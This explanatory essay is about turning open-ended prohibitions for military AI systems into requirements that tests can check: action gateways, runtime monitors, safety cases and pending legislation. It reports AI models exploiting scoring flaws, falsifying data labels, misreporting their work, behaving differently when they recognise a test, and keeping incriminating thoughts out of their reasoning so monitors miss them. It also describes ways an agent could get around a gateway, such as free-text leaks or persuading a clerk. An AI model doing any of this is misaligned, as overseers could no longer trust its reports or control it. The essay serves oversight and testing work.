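Later models have produced cleaner results. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that in the latest comparison by Gray Swan, a testing company, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited flaws in the scoring in 0.8% of runs, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 62.8%. Astra's low rate may reflect better training, better recognition of tests, or both. On another set of tests, peralice at first thought Fable 5.2 was almost entirely honest and suspected the grading program of false alarms. On closer inspection, peralice found that the grader was right and that the model had misreported which numbers its code used.

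Apollo was similarly cautious about Astra. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo had only three days, and Astra often remarked that it was in a test, so Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior gave no substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue any assessment of a model for a similar reason.

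### Making tests harder to tell from use

Tests need to become more realistic with each generation of models to remain hard to recognize. Infobae reports that OpenAI has found that each generation detects tests better than the last, so a setting that seemed real to one may look artificial to the next. Inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that seem too convenient can reveal that a scenario is a test.

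Evaluators can replay records of real use instead of inventing scenarios. In a simulation based on its staff's coding tasks, OpenAI kept the earlier turns of each conversation fixed and had the new model, Astra, produce only the last turn, while another AI model imitated the responses of outside tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. A judge model asked to pick the real record from each pair of real and replayed records chose the replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected for a perfect imitation.

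The replays also gave some evidence that Astra's improvement over Sol was not just a result of behaving well when it recognized a test. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for severe misbehavior when OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test. This check isn't conclusive, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Li and colleagues found another weakness in replays. Even after they regenerated several messages in a record, the writing style of the model that originally produced it still affected how test-like the record seemed.

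Testers may be able to detect recognition that the model doesn't mention by looking at its activations. Suppressing that recognition lets them compare behavior with and without it. This requires access to the model's internals, which vendors of closed models rarely give. The method also needs checking for each model, because the signal that Heidari and colleagues found was strong in some layers and useless or misleading in others. When they changed the activations too much, some models returned empty or garbled answers, which don't show how the model would behave in use.

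Monitoring a system after fielding avoids the need to imitate real use, and it is how Volkswagen was caught. But it finds violations only after they happen. Many monitors for AI models also rely on reading the models' reasoning, which is becoming less dependable. When OpenAI told models to change how they wrote their reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for Sol. A model with that much control over its reasoning could also keep incriminating thoughts out of what it writes.

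Military conditions probably limit replay more than the other methods. The truck system handles inspections every day in peacetime, so the army could collect thousands of genuine records and replay them. But the anti-drone gun may go years without a real attack, and recordings from an earlier war would show that war's drones and tactics. An exercise can fill some of the gap, but it is also a test and may contain signs of one, such as safety restrictions and friendly aircraft on agreed routes.

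Secrecy makes outside checking harder. The researchers in West Virginia could test cars that anyone could buy, but few people outside the government can measure what a weapon does in the field. The army may be unable to send classified records to the model's developer, and the developer may refuse to share the model's internals. If the developer agrees, cleared evaluators can examine the model's activations inside a classified facility, so secrecy hinders this kind of check less than it hinders independent field tests. Monitoring can continue in wartime if the system stores its own logs, but by the time the first wartime data arrives, a violation could already kill people.

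## What can a defense program require in place of "never"?

A program can replace an open-ended prohibition with several narrower requirements, each of which a finite check can settle. For example, the army's truck maintenance system is an AI agent, meaning a model that takes actions through software tools, and its contract forbids it to act outside its authorized scope.

According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), engineers who write requirements for such systems tend to make one of two mistakes. The first is to write a prohibition that is too broad or too narrow. In the guidebook's example, a robot arm has to pick up a tool without touching anything else. The requirement "the arm shall not contact objects" contradicts the requirement that the arm grasp the tool, but a list of forbidden objects will omit something that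 later enters the workspace. The second mistake is to drop the behavior from the requirements as untestable, which leaves the designer to guess what the buyer wants.

A list of forbidden actions for the truck system would be incomplete in the same way as the list of objects, but a list of permitted actions can be complete because the army decides what goes on it.

### Four requirements for one prohibition

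The army could replace "the agent shall not act outside its authorized scope" with these requirements:

1. Every external action shall pass through a gateway, a small program between the agent and everything outside its own workspace.
2. The gateway shall block every action that is not on the approved list.
3. The agent shall attempt a blocked action in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks, at 95% confidence, under stated conditions.
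4. Within two seconds of a stop command, the gateway shall stop passing actions.

The first requirement still contains "every", but it concerns the wiring and accounts of one installation, which an inspector can list. If the agent's computer connects only to the gateway, and only the gateway holds the passwords for purchasing and email, the gateway is the agent's only electronic route out. Testers can test this by trying to reach the purchasing system directly from the agent's computer. The inspector has to check the installed equipment as well as the drawings, because a mistake in a router's settings gave models an unintended route in one of AISI's tests.

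For the second requirement, an entry on the list might permit orders for any part in the army's catalog, from any of 40 approved suppliers, for up to $2,000 each and up to 20 times a day. With L as the list, the gateway has to satisfy

∀a: the gateway passes a ⇒ a ∈ L

This covers every action a, including ones nobody has thought of. Engineers can prove it because the gateway only compares the fields of an order with the entries on a list. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook says that formal verification aims to analyze every possible state of a system, but becomes resource-intensive for large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. A gateway of a few hundred lines that handles only purchase orders and messages avoids both problems. The department estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of conditions,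 but the gateway makes the same comparison in all of them.

The third requirement needs a test campaign. Testers need about 3,000 tasks if they see no blocked attempts, about 4,750 if they see one, and about 6,300 if they see two. The stated conditions have to include the model version, its instructions and the mix of tasks, since a change in any of them could change the rate.

Limiting how often the agent attempts forbidden actions is useful even when a gateway blocks them, because the gateway could have a flaw. Suppose the agent attempts a forbidden action once in 1,000 tasks, and the gateway wrongly passes one in 10,000 of those attempts. A forbidden action then gets through about once in 10 million tasks. As with the barriers in a warhead, multiplying the two rates assumes that they are independent, and an agent that searches for weaknesses in the gateway violates that assumption. Frequent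 attempts are therefore a reason for concern about the gateway as well as the agent.

An agent that recognizes tests may make fewer attempts during them. But the gateway also records attempts in real use, so the army can keep checking the rate after fielding the agent. At 200 tasks a day, the army would have data from 3,000 real tasks in about two weeks. The gateway stops the attempts it records, so the army can measure the rate without waiting for damage to occur.

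The fourth requirement applies to the gateway because a stop command that relied on the agent's cooperation would raise the same doubts as the agent. Engineers can calculate the longest possible delay, and testers can measure it under full load. They also need to know how much the agent could do during that delay. A two-second delay hardly matters for an agent limited to 20 orders a day, but an agent that sends 50 messages a second could send 100 more.

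Dividing the prohibition this way also helps when the army replaces the model. Testers must collect the evidence on attempted violations all over again, but the evidence about the gateway stays valid as long as the gateway doesn't change. The department similarly recommends code isolation, which separates safety-critical software from the rest so that changes to noncritical parts need less testing.

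### Harm through permitted actions

The four requirements don't prevent the agent from doing harm with actions on the list. It could order brake pads that no truck needs, from an approved supplier and within the price limit. Twenty orders a day at $2,000 each come to $1.2 million in 30 days. The army can lower that figure by tightening the limits, but limits low enough to make waste trivial would probably also stop the agent from keeping the trucks supplied.

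Free text is a larger gap, because if an order has a field for notes to the supplier, the agent can put anything in it, including a unit's location. The army could remove the field or restrict it to a menu of standard phrases, but it can't remove the text of reports to officers, since writing them is part of the agent's job. An agent could also persuade a clerk to place a forbidden order by hand, and that order would bypass the gateway.

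The approved list will sometimes block actions the army would have wanted. If the only supplier with a vital part isn't on the list, someone has to approve an exception. The more exceptions there are, the less carefully that person is likely to read each one.

### Citations that lead to a record

"The system shall not fabricate a source" can be rewritten in a similar way. Each citation in a report shall include a record number, and a checking program shall withhold the report unless every number matches a record in the inspection database. The agent must also not have permission to create records, or it could enter an invented inspection in the database and cite it.

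This rule doesn't catch misreporting, because the agent can still misstate what a real record contains. The army could reduce this risk by having an ordinary program copy the result from the record into the report, so that the agent writes only the commentary. A clerk could then compare a random sample of the commentary with the records. If 300 sampled comments contain no errors, the upper confidence bound on the share with errors is 1%. The checks can't catch a mechanic's false entry, but in that case the agent hasn't fabricated anything.

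US procurement rules currently use much broader language. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon issued contract templates on October 20, 2026, to carry out a White House memo. The memo requires language models to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". That is a positive requirement, but it is as open-ended as a ban on false answers. The memo asks agencies to make compliance a condition of payment and to support ending a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. A contracting officer who wanted something to check before paying could add the rule on record numbers. (The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it there where practicable.)

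### Taking over from the complex system

The gateway can refuse a purchase order, but refusing a steering command would leave a moving vehicle on its existing course. For vehicles and weapons, engineers use runtime assurance, in which a simpler, verified component monitors a complex one in operation and overrides it at a set limit. The department's autonomy guidebook describes a deterministic "wrapper" with the authority to guide the system to a fail-safe condition.

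Suppose the army wants an unmanned truck that shall not enter an active runway. Engineers first define the limit as a line on a map. They then build a monitor that continuously measures the truck's speed and its distance from the line. When the truck gets too close, the monitor takes control from the driving software and applies the brakes. It also records the event so engineers can find out why the software drove there.

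"Too close" follows from physics. Let v be the highest speed the truck could reach before the brakes take hold, t the delay before they do, and a the rate at which they slow the truck. The monitor has to intervene at a distance of at least

d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 10 meters per second, with a half-second delay and braking at 5 meters per second squared, the truck needs 15 meters to stop. At 20 meters per second, it needs 50 meters. If the monitor always intervenes while the truck is still at least that far from the line, the truck stops before the line whatever the driving software was doing. Engineers still have to verify the position measurement, the delay and the brakes. On ice, braking might fall to 1 meter per second squared, and the stopping distance at 10 meters per second would rise to 55 meters. A monitor set for dry ground would then let the truck slide onto the runway.

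The department acknowledges that defining the limit and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. It is manageable for a runway, which doesn't move, but a monitor for "shall not hit a person" would be about as complicated as the software it supervises. The department also notes that runtime assurance makes a system more complex, takes computing power and must itself be verified. It allows for machine learning in the part that detects anomalies, but using it there makes the monitor more complex and harder to verify.

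Runtime assurance takes a somewhat different form in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published seven months earlier. There, a machine learning model runs in parallel with a less capable but more dependable one, and a decision module chooses which output to use. The module might consider whether

- the system is in a state that was rare or unknown during training;
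- the current input lies outside the range of the training and test data;
- the output lies outside the range that developers have observed;
- a very small change in the input would change the output.

The runway monitor checks whether the truck is about to cross a line, whereas this module estimates whether the model can be trusted at that moment. The module can be used where nobody can draw a line, but it supports a prohibition less well because it would let through a wrong answer if the input was familiar, the output looked ordinary, and small changes didn't affect that output.

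Under the Department of Defense's AI guidebook, testers have to verify that the monitor identifies in real time when the model is undependable. They also have to verify that switching to the alternate and back is prompt and reliable, and that the alternate performs the mission adequately when it takes over. They look for harmful interactions between the parts and check that the arrangement works within the available power and cooling. If the alternate is a human operator, testers have to consider the operator's attention, fatigue and response time.

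False alarms matter too. A monitor that makes ten checks a second and raises a false alarm on one in every 10,000 will interrupt the system about every 17 minutes, and a crew in combat might well switch the monitor off.

Neither guidebook was written for an agent like the truck maintenance system. The autonomy guidebook excludes business systems that don't act physically, and the AI guidebook leaves generative AI to future releases. Their methods still apply to the gateway, which is ordinary software, but they help much less with measuring how often a language model attempts something forbidden.

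### Putting the argument together

By this point the army has inspection reports, a proof, test results and logs, and someone must judge whether together they support the original prohibition. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. The department recommends starting with a top-level claim. For the truck system, the claim might be that a particular version, in a particular depot, takes no external action the army hasn't authorized.

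The engineers then divide the claim into subclaims specific enough for evidence to support:

- All external actions pass through the gateway.
- The gateway passes only actions on the list.
- The list contains only actions that the army meant to authorize.
- The installed gateway is the one that engineers verified.
- Nobody carries out forbidden actions on the agent's behalf.

The engineers collect evidence for each subclaim and explain why it is sufficient. The proof about the gateway supports the second subclaim but not the third, which needs a logistics officer to read the list. The engineers also look for "defeaters", reasons the argument might fail. One defeater of the last subclaim is that the agent could persuade a clerk to place an order. The engineers could answer it by applying the same list of suppliers to clerks' accounts, or admit that the claim is too strong and narrow it. The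 department advises developing the case alongside the system, while the engineers can still change the design.

Small doubts accumulate in such an argument. If the top claim needs all five subclaims and the engineers are 95% sure of each, their confidence in the top claim could be as low as

1 − (5 × 0.05) = 75%

The department accepts that overall confidence is hard to assess, especially when it depends on subjective judgments, and that large cases are time-consuming and hard to manage. But engineers can at least use the calculation to see where more work would help. If they are 99.9% sure of the proof and 80% sure about the clerks, more work on the proof would waste money.

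The contract has to require the evidence. In the AI guidebook, the department notes that buyers get expanded diagnostic information, such as records of how a model reached its decisions, only if they contract for it. Developers may regard training data and model details as trade secrets. The department suggests asking for bids with different levels of access, so the buyer can weigh a higher price against the testing that better access would save. For the truck system, the army would want at least the gateway's logs and notice of every change to the model.

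### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is an assurance case about safety. The best-known objection to safety cases comes from a British accident. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in flight, probably because fuel had reached a hot-air pipe. All 14 people on board died. The defense contractor BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

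Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, described that safety case in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) as "a lamentable job from start to finish". It contained many errors and missed the key dangers. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the people writing the case treated it as paperwork to support a conclusion they had already reached.

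Those 30 years were in effect a long clean test. The safety case should have examined where fuel could leak and what could ignite it, which the flying record couldn't show. Instead, those preparing it concluded from the record that a careful search was unnecessary.

The usual remedy is to have an independent reviewer challenge the case. The reviewer can try to prove the opposite claim, for example that the agent can get an order past the gateway. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to check the work properly. Formal independence is therefore a weak safeguard. The reviewer also needs time, access to the evidence and the authority to reject the case without losing future work. Haddon-Cave also recommended calling the documents "risk cases" to direct their authors' attention to what could go wrong.

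The objection is a good reason to distrust a safety case that nobody has tried to refute. It doesn't support going without a safety case, because officials would then make the same judgment with less of their reasoning written down for others to challenge.

British practice still centers on safety cases. Under Defence Standard 00-56, a contractor must supply a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. British safety law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, so the contractor must also explain why reducing them further would cost far more than it is worth. American programs rely more on a prescribed process for listing hazards, rating them and tracking what engineers do about them. The British approach gives a contractor more freedom to argue from the design, which suits prohibitions, but also more room to argue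 toward the answer it wants. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence added JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which requires defense organizations to name senior officers responsible for how they use AI.

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training frontier models, the most capable ones. Such a case has to begin before the model is finished, so it would presumably depend mostly on barriers around the training run and experience with earlier models. The Nimrod objection applies here too, because a company that has already paid for the computers has a strong interest in concluding that training is safe.

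### Who signs for the remaining risk

Some risk remains however good the case is, and an official has to accept it. MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, requires this acceptance before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard. How senior the official must be depends on how severe and how likely the possible accident is. The table uses the standard's example scale for a hazard that could kill someone.

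| Probability over the life of an item | Risk level | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 or more | High | The service's top acquisition official |
| From one in a million to one in 1,000 | Serious | The executive in charge of a group of programs |
| Less than one in a million | Medium | The program manager |

For high and serious risks, a representative of the users must also formally agree. This gives some protection to the soldiers affected by the decision.

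Clean tests alone seldom move a deadly hazard down this scale. If an agent takes 10,000 actions over its life, and any of them could kill someone, a lifetime probability below one in 1,000 requires a rate below one in 10 million per action. Testers would need about 30 million clean actions to support that rate. A program manager who wants to accept the risk without going to a more senior official therefore needs barriers or a proof. The failure probability of a single software function is difficult to determine, so the standard also relies on levels of rigor.

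In the autonomy guidebook, the department recommends that programs document their risk tolerance and specify acceptable ranges of behavior before deployment. For the truck system, the official might sign a record with these entries:

- In 3,000 depot tasks, the tested version made no blocked attempts, so the upper confidence bound is 0.1%.
- The agent could waste up to $1.2 million a month through permitted orders.
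- Up to 1% of its comments on inspections may be wrong.
- The acceptance expires when the developer changes the model or the army changes the list.

Such a record shows that the army has not verified "never" and identifies who decided to field the system anyway. It also gives users figures to compare with what they see. If the gateway blocks ten attempts in the first 1,000 tasks, the rate the official relied on when accepting the risk no longer holds, and the official should reconsider.

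Autonomy makes it harder to decide who is responsible. The department observes that when a system acts without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester, but it warns that inadequate testing shifts the risk back to the user. The official who signs should therefore know whether inadequate testing has left the user with that risk.

One idea in the AI guidebook could weaken these limits. The department expects that better knowledge of an AI system's performance will let programs accept a shortfall on one requirement in return for exceeding the target on another, provided the mission still succeeds. Such trades make sense for range and speed, but in the truck system they could excuse more attempts by the agent to exceed its scope because it also finds parts faster. A program can prevent this by stating in advance which requirements cannot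 be traded.

### What Congress has proposed

The army can observe its own gateway, but the developer may know about misbehavior that has never occurred in the depot. A Senate bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would require large AI suppliers to tell the Pentagon about such misbehavior. Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it on September 29, 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would cover companies that have or are seeking at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts, if they have also spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years or use a model from a company that has.

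*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that deals mostly with theft, espionage and sabotage, but would also require suppliers to disclose past evasions of safeguards, unprompted autonomous actions and other "concerning" behavior. Suppliers would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report worrying conduct after finding it material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate and complete.

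These reports would be useful as possible defeaters. If a developer disclosed that its model had evaded a safeguard elsewhere, the army could check whether its own gateway had the same weakness. The bill wouldn't verify any prohibition, though. A supplier can report only what it detects, and the seven-day deadline starts only after it finds the behavior to be material. A 90-day certificate could also be out of date for a department that wants new models within 30 days of their release.

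Section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law that sets defense policy, requires the Pentagon to create a team for AI model assessment and oversight. The team's work includes developing a framework for assessing models across the department. This framework could make results from different programs easier to compare, but each program will still need to write prohibitions that testers can check.

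The next authorization act was unfinished at the start of December 2026. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the bill passed by the full House with the Senate Armed Services Committee's version. In mid-November, lawmakers still had to negotiate a joint text, and *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026) called the bill's future uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuing push for the final version to limit chip exports.

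The Banks-Gillibrand bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and neither chamber has passed it. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the next Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, and Democrats will take control of the committees. Unless the bill becomes law before then, on its own or as part of the authorization act, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
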